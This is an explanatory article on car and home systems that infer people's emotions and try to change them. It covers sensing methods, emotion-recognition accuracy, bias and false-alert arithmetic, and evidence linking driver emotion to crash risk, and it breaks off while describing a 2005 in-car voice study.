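# Cars and homes that sense emotion and try to change it

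## What mood-steering systems are and where they exist

A mood-steering system estimates a person's emotional state and tries to shift it by changing their surroundings or the content they see and hear. The two main settings are cars and homes. Most of the hardware is ordinary, such as cameras, microphones and heart-rate sensors for input, and lights, speakers, heating and screens for output. The ideas come from affective computing, the research field that builds machines to detect, respond to or simulate emotion. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, Weber and Alt, 2020), a literature review written partly at BMW, gives road safety as the main motive for this work in cars, because drivers' emotions influence how they drive.

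### One trip home, step by step

A hypothetical commuter is driving home through heavy traffic. A camera behind the steering wheel films her face and a microphone records her voice. Software labels her "stressed". The car dims the cabin lights and plays slow music, and sometimes it also suggests a stop at a coffee shop whose owner has paid for the suggestion. The system repeats this cycle of sensing, estimating her mood and acting on it, and any step can go wrong.

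The sensors detect signs that tend to accompany feelings, not the feelings themselves. Doerfler and Stark's *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems* examines the patents of two leading suppliers: Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, and Affectiva, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and now belongs to the Swedish eye-tracking company Smart Eye. One Affectiva patent lists visual cues such as smiles, squints and furrowed brows, and audio cues such as sighs, yawns, pitch, loudness and speech rate. Cerence adds steering-wheel sensors that measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. Other researchers have tried steering and acceleration patterns, thermal cameras and headbands that record brain activity, though Braun and colleagues found a preference for sensors that the driver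 can ignore.

Software then uses the signals to estimate the person's emotion, often on two scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Fury and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while boredom is mildly unpleasant and low in arousal. On scales from −1 to 1, the commuter might score −0.4 for valence and 0.6 for arousal, a region the software's designers might have labelled "stressed". Many systems skip the scales and produce only a label. Distinct emotions such as anger are easier to provoke in an experiment and to detect than points on a continuous scale. Either way, the result is a guess whose accuracy needs to be checked separately.

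A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, then picks an intervention, which is the change the system makes. Engineers can write the policy by hand. In the commuter's car, it might halve the lights and start the slow playlist if valence has stayed below −0.3 and arousal above 0.5 for thirty seconds. Sina's *未来的AI座舱能治“路怒”？* (2026) describes a graded version from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. When the driver is relaxed, the cockpit recommends music or films. When a traffic jam or a car cutting in upsets the driver, it uses speech and coloured light to soothe them. When the driver is close to road rage, it intervenes by speaking less often, so as not to make matters worse.

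The alternative is a learned policy, which comes to favour actions that were followed by good readings. Someone has to define "good" by choosing a target mood, the state the system is meant to produce. Many researchers assume that drivers are safest at medium arousal and fairly positive valence.

After the person responds, the sensors take a new reading. If the commuter's brow relaxes two minutes after the music starts, the reading is the same whether the music helped or the traffic jam cleared. A learned policy will be updated as if the music caused the change, unless its designers built in a way to test the alternative. If the software mistook a squint into the evening sun for stress, it will record the music as a success when a cloud covers the sun and the squint goes away.

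### What an outside system can act on

Psychologists distinguish emotions from moods. An emotion is a short reaction to something specific, such as the commuter's anger at a van that cuts in front of her. A mood, such as the irritability she has felt since lunch, is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything. Carmakers tend to use "mood" for both. The difference matters for timing, because her anger may pass before the lights finish dimming, while her irritability may last the whole trip.

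The psychologist James Gross developed the standard account of how people regulate emotions, the process model. In this model, an emotion unfolds in a sequence: a situation, attention to some part of it, an appraisal of what it means, and a response. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of an employee being criticised by their boss. The employee focuses on the boss's angry eyes, concludes that dismissal is coming, and responds with a racing heart and an apology. The apology may soften the boss, which creates a new situation and starts the sequence again. A person in a car is already going through this cycle when the car adds its own cycle of sensing their emotion and trying to change it.

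In the model, regulation can happen at five points, which *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* illustrates with a horror film. A viewer can pick a comedy instead (selecting the situation), turn on the lights or mute the sound (modifying it), close their eyes (moving attention), remind themselves that it is only a film (changing the appraisal), or take deep breaths (modulating the response). Psychologists call it extrinsic emotion regulation when one person does this for another, and in a mood-steering car a machine does it instead.

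All five points have a version in the car. A new route around a traffic jam changes the situation, and a podcast shifts the driver's attention. Spoken reassurance is meant to change the driver's appraisal of the situation. *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026) presents a research framework that provides such reassurance. Its software combines the emotion in a driver's speech with a view of the road, and gives a safety reminder before offering words that fit the driver's emotion. A seat massage or cooler air acts on the bodily response.

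It is harder to say where dimmed lights fit in Gross's model of emotion regulation. Turning on a lamp during a horror film removes part of the cause of the fear, because the darkness is part of what frightens the viewer. Dimming a car's cabin lights doesn't change the traffic that upsets a commuter, so if it helps, it probably does so by calming a reaction that has already begun. Gross's model predicts that regulation at this response stage takes more effort and works less well than regulation earlier in the sequence. However, *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes* points out that researchers have mostly applied the model to people managing their own feelings. The model is a reason to doubt that dimming the lights works well in cars, but only experiments with drivers can settle the question.

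### Three decades of prototypes

Rosalind Picard of MIT started affective computing as a field in the 1990s and published her book *Affective Computing* in 1997. Sensing emotion was a main concern from the beginning. By June 2015, a carmaker was also describing ways to change it. Jaguar Land Rover (2015) suggested that a car able to monitor a driver's stress could help to reduce it through mood lighting, audio settings and climate control. Hyundai's 2017 concept cockpit had "Mood Bursts", which The Truth About Cars' *It's Blissss* (2017) described as brief changes in the cabin that worked by contrast instead of steady soothing. The seat could straighten if a posture sensor found the driver losing alertness.

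In December 2018 Kia's *CES 2019* (2018) announced Real-time Emotion Adaptive Driving, or R.E.A.D., a concept developed with the Affective Computing group at MIT's Media Lab and shown at a Las Vegas trade fair the next month. The system was to read bodily signals and tailor the cabin to them. Kia pitched it for a future of self-driving cars, where nobody needs to calm a passenger for the sake of road safety, and instead promised "a more joyful mobility experience".

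Jaguar Land Rover's *The Car That Responds to Your Mood* (July 2019) describes the best-documented design, a research system that would use a driver-facing camera and biometric sensing to adjust heating, media and lighting. It would switch the lighting to calming colours when the driver seemed stressed, play a favourite playlist when they seemed weary, and lower the temperature when they yawned. Over time it would learn the driver's preferences. The company was also trialling a version for rear passengers, with a camera in the headrest, that could dim the lights, tint the windows and raise the temperature to help a tired passenger sleep. In a demonstration video that CIO Australia quoted, a synthetic voice tells the driver they are feeling bored and offers a cooking podcast.

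Intel's undated video *Affective Computing in the Home* depicts the most extensive home system. In it, the engineer Daria Loi describes Eric, who comes home after a stressful day while his wife Cindy is abroad. The house plays music that has relaxed him before and adjusts the lights and temperature. It shows holiday photographs chosen based on the family's stored emotional reactions, leaving out any that might remind him of work. Because cooking relaxes him, it suggests cancelling the dinner reservation. During the meal, cameras and microphones track faces, voices and laughter, and the house emails Cindy that her family is having a good time. Later it prompts the children through their wearable devices to wash the dishes. The system thus manages what the rest of the household does and knows, as well as Eric's mood.

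Amazon sold a device that read emotion but left the wearer to decide what to do about it. The Halo Band, a wristband unveiled in August 2020, had an optional feature that listened to the wearer's conversations and gave feedback on tone of voice, GeekWire reported. The feature, called Tone, used the speed, pitch, rhythm and intensity of speech to report on the wearer's energy and positivity, according to *Amazon Halo* (2023). The next model, Halo View, had no microphone, but Mozilla's *Amazon Halo View* (2022) found that tone analysis was still available through the phone app. Amazon ended support for Halo on 31 July 2023, and the devices and app stopped working the next day. The company was cutting thousands of jobs at the time, so the closure is weak evidence about whether people wanted a device to analyse their tone of voice.

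### What exists in late 2026

Drowsiness monitors are far more common than mood-steering systems, but they don't belong in the same count. They estimate whether a driver is fit to drive and warn or intervene if not, without aiming for a particular mood. By 2019, Jaguar Land Rover had one in all its vehicles. It judged drowsiness chiefly from the car's position in the lane and warned the driver with a flashing coffee cup. Volvo and Audi announced or sold camera-based monitors of attention and wakefulness in the same period. Researchers also separate these tasks. *InCarEmo* (2026), a collection of video, sound and dialogue from scripted scenes in car cabins, treats emotion recognition, fatigue detection and distraction monitoring as three different problems. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction.

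The same camera can be used to monitor drowsiness or mood, since one that watches for closing eyelids can also film a frown. Jaguar Land Rover presented mood detection as the next generation of its driver tracking. A buyer who sees a cabin camera on the specification sheet therefore knows little about what the software does with the pictures.

Most assistants on sale wait for a request. *Our Cars Can Talk* (2025) describes most car assistants as limited to voice interaction, navigation and entertainment, with a few advanced systems that also measure emotional states through breathing and heart rate. *AI上车，让汽车学会“察言观色”* (Wang and Ling, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Li Auto L9 Livis, a Chinese car released in May 2026, can close the windows, play a song, find a destination and adjust the ambience in response to a single sentence from the driver.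 In the same article, the head of SAIC Volkswagen describes cars that can sense emotion as a direction for the industry.

General Motors (GM) is putting Gemini, Google's conversational assistant, into about 4 million cars in the US from model year 2022 onwards, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. The rollout shows that a carmaker can change what a cabin does years after selling the car, so a system that a buyer judged acceptable at the dealership may later work differently. The rollout is not evidence of mood steering.

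Homes seem to be in much the same position as cars, though the evidence is older. TNW's *Your future home wants to read your mood* (2022) contrasted products such as Philips Hue lamps, whose owners choose a scene called "relax" or "focus", with future homes that would detect the mood themselves. There is little public evidence that any home product has since started doing this.

The Tsinghua laboratory is closer to the full loop. In June 2026, Du, Li and Jia watched student researchers there drive in a simulator while instruments recorded their brain activity, skin conductance and heart-rate variability (*给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱*, 2026). Li Bingxian, a doctoral student at the laboratory, described some early attempts at deployment but said that wide use on the road was still some way off. The Spanish supplier Antolin has a research project called Genius, which would sense emotional and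 cognitive states and automatically change a cabin's light, sound or smell in response, according to Automotive Interiors World. Many studies of such prototypes use no working detector. Researchers often induce the emotion themselves or have a hidden person act as the software, assuming that detection will improve.

GM's patent application US20250222937A1 covers nearly everything in the commuter's car. *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?*, from the patent-research firm GreyB, describes a system in which cameras, microphones and biometric sensors feed a trained model that classifies the occupant's state as positive (happy, relaxed, calm) or negative (stressed, anxious, irritated). A controller then adjusts lighting, music, airflow, seat massage or scent, or suggests another route. GreyB says these changes happen without any action by the occupant, but also mentions a prompt that asks for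 approval first.

Another GM filing, *Vehicle System and Method for Adjusting Interior Control Settings* (2024), describes a system that combines the current emotions of everyone in the car into one list of numbers and maps that list to cabin settings. A filing published the same month covers countermeasures to a driver's poor mental state, up to and including taking control of some vehicle functions, according to Motor1's *GM Patented an Anti Road-Rage System*. A third, published in May 2026, is for a trivia game that adapts to the car's location and the players' mood, which GM (2026) proposes to assess from tone of voice and speech patterns.

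Another design lets the driver choose how to calm a distressed occupant. longform.social's *In-Vehicle Occupant Monitoring and Calming System* (2025) describes a system that uses sensors to detect distress, then shows the driver a picture and a list of options: play a video, change the lights, or gently rock the seat.

A patent filing is evidence that a company wanted to claim an idea, but not that the idea works or that a product is coming. GM's filing is a published application, as the "A1" at the end of its number indicates, although headlines have called it a "patent."

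| System | Standing | Responds to | Changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto L9 Livis assistant | On sale | Spoken requests | Windows, music, destination, ambience | Wang and Ling |
| Philips Hue scenes | On sale | The owner's choice of scene | Lighting | TNW |
| Amazon Halo's Tone | Withdrawn in 2023 | Voice | Nothing; reports to the wearer | Amazon |
| Jaguar Land Rover's mood detection | Research, with a rear-seat trial, in 2019 | Face and biometric signals | Light, media, climate | Jaguar Land Rover |
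| Tsinghua's cockpit | Laboratory research, early deployment attempts | Driver's emotional state | Music, films, speech, light | Sina |
| Kia's R.E.A.D. | Concept, 2019 | Bodily signals | Cabin conditions | Kia |
| Intel's smart home | Scenario on video | Data from personal devices, face, voice | Music, light, photographs, plans | Intel |
| GM's US20250222937A1 | Patent application | Face, voice, biometric signals | Light, music, air, massage, scent, route | GreyB |

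None of the products in that table that are on sale both infers a feeling and acts on it without being asked. The designs that do both are in laboratories, show cars and filings.

Real proposals come close to the commuter's coffee stop. Wu Ruiyi, a researcher at the Tsinghua laboratory, told reporters that a future cockpit might set the air conditioning, play favourite music and even order a coffee on the way to work. Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly* (September 2026) reported that carmakers see their assistants as a way to sell software and subscriptions, a business on course to bring GM $10.5 billion this year. According to the article, future assistants will use data about the driver and the vehicle to recommend things such as a service appointment or a coffee break. Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at Mobility Global, expects people to use a friendlier assistant more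 and be more open to buying what it offers. The invented car goes further because an emotion label triggers the suggestion and the coffee shop pays for the suggestion to be made.

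## Checking whether the system reads emotion correctly

Everything the commuter's car does depends on the label "stressed", but published accuracy scores are less useful for checking that label than they appear. Many measure whether software agrees with the emotion an actor was told to show, or with the judgment of strangers who watched a recording, and either can differ from what the person felt.

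### How a signal becomes an estimate

Facial software usually starts by finding the face in each frame of video. It then scores individual muscle movements, called action units, such as lowering the brow or raising the corners of the lips. The units come from the Facial Action Coding System, a manual for human observers that takes a lot of time to apply, as *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* notes. Finally, the software maps combinations of units to emotions. Newer software often skips the units. The neural network used in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) takes up to a second of video, at six frames a second, and predicts what share of human raters would apply each of 30 labels to the face.

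A voice recording holds both the words and how someone says them. Older systems measured pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses directly. Current ones tend to pass the recording through a large network trained on speech, such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns it into a long list of numbers. A much smaller classifier then learns which patterns in those numbers go with which emotion label. Many systems also transcribe the words and analyse the text.

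Heart rate and skin conductance mostly track arousal, so they can suggest that the commuter is worked up but not whether she is enjoying it. Reviews cited in *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* found no robust bodily pattern that separates one emotion from another. Heart-rate variability, the small changes in timing from beat to beat, is similarly ambiguous. *Audiovisual Affect Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karas, Schuller and Schuller, 2024), a review funded by BMW, cites studies that used it to estimate stress, fatigue, arousal and comfort.

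Behaviour is the least direct channel. Steering-wheel sensors can measure muscle tension, a car can log hard braking, and a music service can infer preferences from browsing and skipped songs. But the commuter may brake hard because she is angry or because a child has stepped into the road.

Designers combine channels, hoping that one will correct another's errors. Software can merge the measurements before classifying them, or classify each channel separately and then weigh the results. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) merged voice and text, and their score on podcast speech rose from 0.38 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The gain depends on the channels failing at different moments. If the commuter has just run to her car in the rain, her breathless voice and fast pulse will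 both point to stress, and combining them will make the wrong label more probable.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Most of this software learns from labelled examples, and the labels can come from three sources. A researcher can tell an actor to sound angry, in which case the label "angry" records the instruction. Outside raters can watch or listen to a recording and vote on which emotion it shows. Or the people in the recording can report what they felt.

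Speakers' own reports of what they felt are scarce. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages and listed the source of each one's labels. Twenty-four record only the emotion the speaker meant to express, nine record only what listeners perceived, and two record both. None includes the speaker's own report of the feeling. All seven collections of natural speech rely on listeners for their labels.

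Suppose the commuter squints to find her exit, and four of five raters label her expression "angry". A model that outputs "angry" is scored as correct, and more training on such labels would make it better at predicting raters without correcting the mistake. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has long confused how accurately people infer someone's feelings with how they respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. A mood-steering system has to detect how the person feels, but a model trained on raters' votes predicts how a face looks to strangers.

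Raters also disagree. In the podcast collection that Feng and colleagues used, each clip had at least five votes, but about 19% of the training clips still had no winning label. The test set contained no such clips, so its scores cover only clips that listeners could agree on, which are probably the easier ones. A car also has to deal with the rest.

Self-report has faults too. People misremember, lack a word for the feeling, or don't want to admit they are irritable, and answering a question about a mood can interrupt it. Self-report is still the best reference available, because the claim being tested is about what the person feels, and no sensor is accurate enough to justify overruling the person's own account.

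### The dispute over facial expressions

Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have their own facial signal, which people everywhere produce and recognise. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation. American students then chose the emotion for each pose from six words. They correctly identified 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad and 51% of the angry, but only 18% of the fearful, which is about what guessing would give. A pose shows what someone believes a sad face looks like, which may differ from how their face looks when they are sad.

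*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether anyone can infer a feeling from a face. It defined reliability as how often people make the predicted expression when they feel an emotion, and specificity as how rarely they make it when they don't. The review drew on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 19% of emotional events, and its intensity had a correlation of 0.32 with measures of the emotion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Specificity was largely unknown because most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion.

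Barrett and colleagues give the example of the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is widely seen as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 judo fighters smiled this way after winning a match, all of them while interacting with other people. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners did. People can also produce this smile when they are not happy, so a system rewarded for smiles could succeed without cheering anyone up. The researchers accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they conclude that neither expression is reliable or specific enough to diagnose a feeling, and the European Commission shares this doubt.

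Defenders of facial signals have replied in two ways, one of which is to reinterpret the statistics. In their meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion with an average effect size of 0.13, or 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted signals. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would be larger still if the meta-analysis had included some relevant studies it left out, such as those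 of amusement.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory and may be enough to show that faces and feelings are linked. But squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in expression account for about 9% of the differences in reported feeling, which is far too little for a car that has to judge one driver at one moment.

The other reply is that six emotions and six stereotyped faces make a poor test. *Mapping the Passions* argues that researchers may learn much more from faces if they measure many more emotions and also consider voice, body and context. Cowen and colleagues later tried this on a large scale and, unlike most researchers, had self-reports to check against. Participants filmed themselves watching 2,185 short videos, from births to practical jokes, and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. This produced 45,231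 recordings.

When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14 when they used a single person's recording. This supports the defenders on the scientific question, but a car has only one driver's face to go on, so it supports the sceptics on the practical one. The study also made prediction easier by telling participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in a pilot had held back their reactions. Driving seems to have the opposite effect. *Driver Emotion Recognition and Regulation Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) describes a simulator study in which driving significantly suppressed facial expression.

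A car has one advantage over a laboratory in that it can film the same person for years. It might learn that a particular driver always squints at five o'clock in October, but she would have to say, at least sometimes, how she felt.

### Scores on natural speech and faces

Tests with several emotions are usually scored with macro-F1. Testers first calculate precision and recall for each emotion. For anger, precision is the share of the software's "angry" labels that were right, and recall is the share of angry clips it found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

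The main recent test on natural speech is the contest described in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025). Its test set had 400 podcast clips for each of eight labels: neutral, happy, sad, angry, disgusted, contemptuous, fearful and surprised. Guessing would score about 0.125. The baseline system scored 0.33, and Feng and colleagues' entry, one of the top three, scored just above 0.41. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports 0.44, higher than any published result from the contest, for a system that its developers finished training after the deadline. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, October 2026) compares many systems on 3,113 clips from a newer version of the same collection, and the best scored 0.40. These systems clearly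 do better than guessing but are far from dependable, and the scores only measure how well they agree with listeners.

Multimodal language models, which accept sound as well as text, have not removed the problem. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested six without training them for the task, and the models scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The best one kept 84% of its score when given only a transcript, so it relied mostly on the words. That is a serious weakness in a car, where the commuter may say "fine" through gritted teeth. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Zhang, Chou and colleagues tried five prompts on two models, and for one collection of acted speech the best and worst prompts were 49 points apart on a 100-point scale. All of these were fairly small open models. The largest commercial assistants may do better, and a carmaker that builds on one should be able to show its score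 on natural speech.

Tests of commercial face software show a similar gap between acted and natural material. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, gave eight products and a group of human observers the same 937 videos of six emotions. The humans did better overall. The products were correct 48% to 62% of the time, and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* also found that people recognised posed expressions more easily, and that software tended to confuse the same emotions as human observers. Because of this similarity, a human reviewer watching the same footage will often miss the software's mistakes, though a seller might present the similarity as proof of quality.

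| Material | Labels | Score | Guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural podcast speech, 2025 contest | 8 | 0.41 macro-F1 | 0.125 | Feng and colleagues |
| Natural podcast speech, best system tested in 2026 | 8 | 0.40 macro-F1 | about 0.1 | Bellver-Soler and colleagues |
| The same clips, untrained audio language models | 8 | 0.16–0.31 macro-F1 | about 0.1 | Bellver-Soler and colleagues |
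| Posed and spontaneous faces, commercial software | 6 | 48–62% correct | 17% | Dupré and colleagues |
| Combined collections including acted clips, driver system | 6 | 85.5% correct | 17% | Zhang |
| Public images, smart-home system | 4 | 69–70% correct | 25% | Valenti, Piscetta and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Automation* |

For results given as percent correct, the score expected from guessing assumes that each label is equally common. Other results are given as macro-F1, which is a different measure, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

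The system with the highest score in the table is designed for drivers, but it was not tested on people driving. Its developers built their dataset from existing collections, including RAVDESS, in which actors speak scripted lines. The smart-home system was tested on images from a public dataset instead of people at home. InCarEmo was recorded in car cabins, but its scenes are scripted.

Real car cabins pose problems that none of these tests cover. Karas and colleagues list low sun, tunnels, tree shadows, faces turned to the side window and people leaning across seats. Road noise, music and overlapping conversation interfere with voice analysis, and the software must also work out who is speaking. Even a correct reading doesn't identify what the emotion is about. A smoother driving style won't help a passenger who is unhappy because of a phone call.

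### Who the software misreads

A system can score well on average and still barely work for one group. Cowen and colleagues trained models on Americans' faces and applied them to Japanese participants, and the other way round. Accuracy dropped, largely because the Japanese participants showed many of the same feelings with smaller movements. It improved greatly once the researchers adjusted for each country's typical intensity. Without that adjustment, a car could label a driver "neutral" when he is furious but his face shows it only slightly. Only 61 people took part in Japan, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

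People from different cultures sometimes disagree about what a facial expression means, as well as how intense it is. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that Western researchers treat as fear, according to work that Barrett and colleagues cite. Raters bring such interpretations to the training data they label.

A person's race and age can also affect how a system reads their emotions. In 2018 the researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of American professional basketball players through two commercial systems. One, Face++, scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. In 2021 Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems and found all four most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older ones. Both studies used still photographs and products that have since changed, so they can't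 show how a 2026 cabin system performs. But because accuracy can differ between groups, a buyer needs the seller's results by race and age as well as the overall figure.

### How many alerts are right

Even a fairly good detector's alerts are usually wrong when the emotion it detects is rare. Suppose the commuter is stressed 10% of the time, and the car's detector has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of her stressed moments) and 80% specificity (it doesn't flag 80% of the others). Out of 1,000 readings, she is stressed in 100, and the detector flags 80 of them. She is not stressed in the other 900, but it flags 180 of those by mistake. Only 80 of the 260 alerts, or 31%, are correct.

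For any detector, with *p* as the share of time the person is stressed:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

For the commuter, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. The overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show that most alerts are false. A broken detector that never produced an alert would be 90% accurate for her, because the emotion it is meant to detect is absent 90% of the time.

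| Detector | Correct alerts per 1,000 readings | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| The original detector, then a question to the driver | 72 | 9 | 89% |

Catching more of the stressed moments hardly helps, because the false alerts come from the much larger number of calm ones. Raising specificity helps far more. But Barrett and colleagues found that most studies of facial expression leave out the false-positive rate, which largely determines whether the car's alerts are right.

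In the last row, the car uses the original detector but asks "Would you like some calmer music?" before it acts. The assumption is that she says yes in 90% of the stressed moments that the detector flags and in 5% of the calm ones. Asking works better than even the much better detector, but the car would ask her 260 times per 1,000 readings, 180 of them when she was not stressed, so a real design would need to limit how often it asks. A second reading from the same camera would help much less than asking, because the sun that made her squint a minute ago is probably still in her eyes.

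The share of alerts that are correct also depends heavily on how often the driver is stressed, which varies with the person and the road. If she is stressed 30% of the time in rush hour, 63% of the original detector's alerts are correct, but fewer than 8% are correct on a quiet Sunday when she is stressed 2% of the time.

### What a buyer or regulator should demand

The seller should report the system's sensitivity and specificity, measured against people's own accounts of how they felt, along with how often they felt each emotion. These accounts are not hard to collect. A car can ask for a rating when it is parked, and a home can ask at random times during the evening. The times should be random because asking only after an alert would never reveal the stressed moments the system missed.

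Results should be separate for each group likely to use the product, including older people and people from each country of sale, with enough data for each. If people are stressed 10% of the time, 1,000 ratings contain about 100 stressed moments, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. With 100 ratings from older drivers, only about 10 would be stressed moments, and the margin would be about 25 points, too wide for a seller to tell a good detector from a poor one for that group.

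The tests should take place in ordinary cars and rooms, with the final hardware in its final position. Car tests should include night driving, low sun, sunglasses, music and a talking passenger. Home tests should include several people, poor light and a television, since actors may sound angry when no one in the family is. Results from a simulator or acted clips can show that a design is worth testing further, but they shouldn't replace these tests.

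The system should be able to output "uncertain", and then either do nothing or ask. For this, its probabilities must be accurate. Of all the readings it marks as 70% likely to be stress, about 70% should turn out to be stress. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that the probabilities from all six untrained language models matched listeners' votes less well than a fixed answer that ignored the recording. Their own system, which learned from the full spread of listeners' votes instead of the winning label, did much better than the fixed answer. A buyer should also ask how often "uncertain" comes up in real use, because a system that gives a verdict on only the easiest tenth of readings can score very well and still be of little use.

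## Testing whether it changes how people feel and drive

Suppose the commuter's car correctly detects that she is stressed, so it dims the lights and starts the slow playlist. She may like that, feel calmer, drive more safely, or get home in a better state for the evening. These are separate outcomes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Researchers have cheered drivers up but made them drive worse, and have also improved people's driving without changing how they said they felt.

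### Strong emotion and crash risk

The safety argument for cars that try to change drivers' moods relies on one finding: drivers who are observably angry, sad, crying or agitated have nearly ten times the usual crash risk, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). The figure comes from *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and Hankey, 2016), which analyzed recordings of everyday driving. Researchers fitted the cars of more than 3,500 American volunteers with cameras, sensors and radar for one to two years. The volunteers drove over 35 million miles, and the analysis covered 905 crashes that caused injury or damage.

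The researchers looked for signs of impairment, including emotion, in the 20 seconds of video before each crash, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. This method detects outbursts but would probably miss the milder stress that makes the commuter's car dim its lights, so the tenfold figure may not apply to her.

The figure also depends on the baseline. The researchers compared emotional driving with "model driving", in which the driver is alert, attentive and sober. Ordinary driving is riskier, because people are distracted for more than half of it and distraction doubles the risk, according to Hankey (2016), in *Distractions and emotions*. If half of ordinary driving has twice the risk of model driving and the other half has the same risk, ordinary driving is 1.5 times as risky on average, so a tenfold increase over model driving is less than a sevenfold increase over ordinary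 driving.

Visible strong emotion is rare, too. NEJM Journal Watch reports that drugs or alcohol, drowsiness and emotion together appeared in 1.92% of ordinary driving and raised crash risk 5.2 times. If a population would have 1,000 crashes with nobody impaired, the impaired 1.92% of driving would produce about 100 crashes instead of 19, adding 81. A system that eliminated all three kinds of impairment would therefore prevent 81 of 1,081 crashes, or about 7.5%. The real share would be lower, because this calculation leaves out crashes added by distraction and other errors, and because emotion is only one of the three.

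All of this assumes that the emotion caused the crashes, which recordings of everyday driving can't establish. If a van swerves in front of the commuter, she may shout and then hit it, and calmer lighting would not have prevented the crash. If she is late to collect a child, she may be both upset and speeding, and driving well above the limit carried about 13 times the risk in the same data. Calming her would help if she is speeding because she is upset, but the recording could look the same if she is speeding only because she is late.

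Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence, because the researcher assigns each driver's mood. Jeon (2016), in *Don't cry while you're driving*, induced anger, sadness or a neutral mood in 61 young drivers. The angry and sad drivers made more errors than the neutral ones and took longer to finish, but they did not judge the risks any differently. This is one argument for a system that acts without being asked, since drivers who don't notice the danger won't ask for help.

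Mood may still be the wrong thing to act on. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, which used a statistical model of drivers in China, found that anger was linked to crash risk entirely through bad driving, and concluded that reducing either the anger or the bad driving could lower the risk. A speed warning might therefore protect the commuter as much as slow music, and the car can measure her speed far more accurately than her mood.

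### Voices that match the driver or reframe the traffic

The best-known result in this field concerns a car's tone of voice. Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, showed 40 adults five minutes of either happy or disturbing film clips. The participants then drove a simulated country road in a PlayStation 2 racing game, using a steering wheel and pedals. A "virtual passenger" called Chris made 36 remarks during the drive, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Half of each group heard an energetic recording of these remarks, and half heard a subdued recording of the same words.

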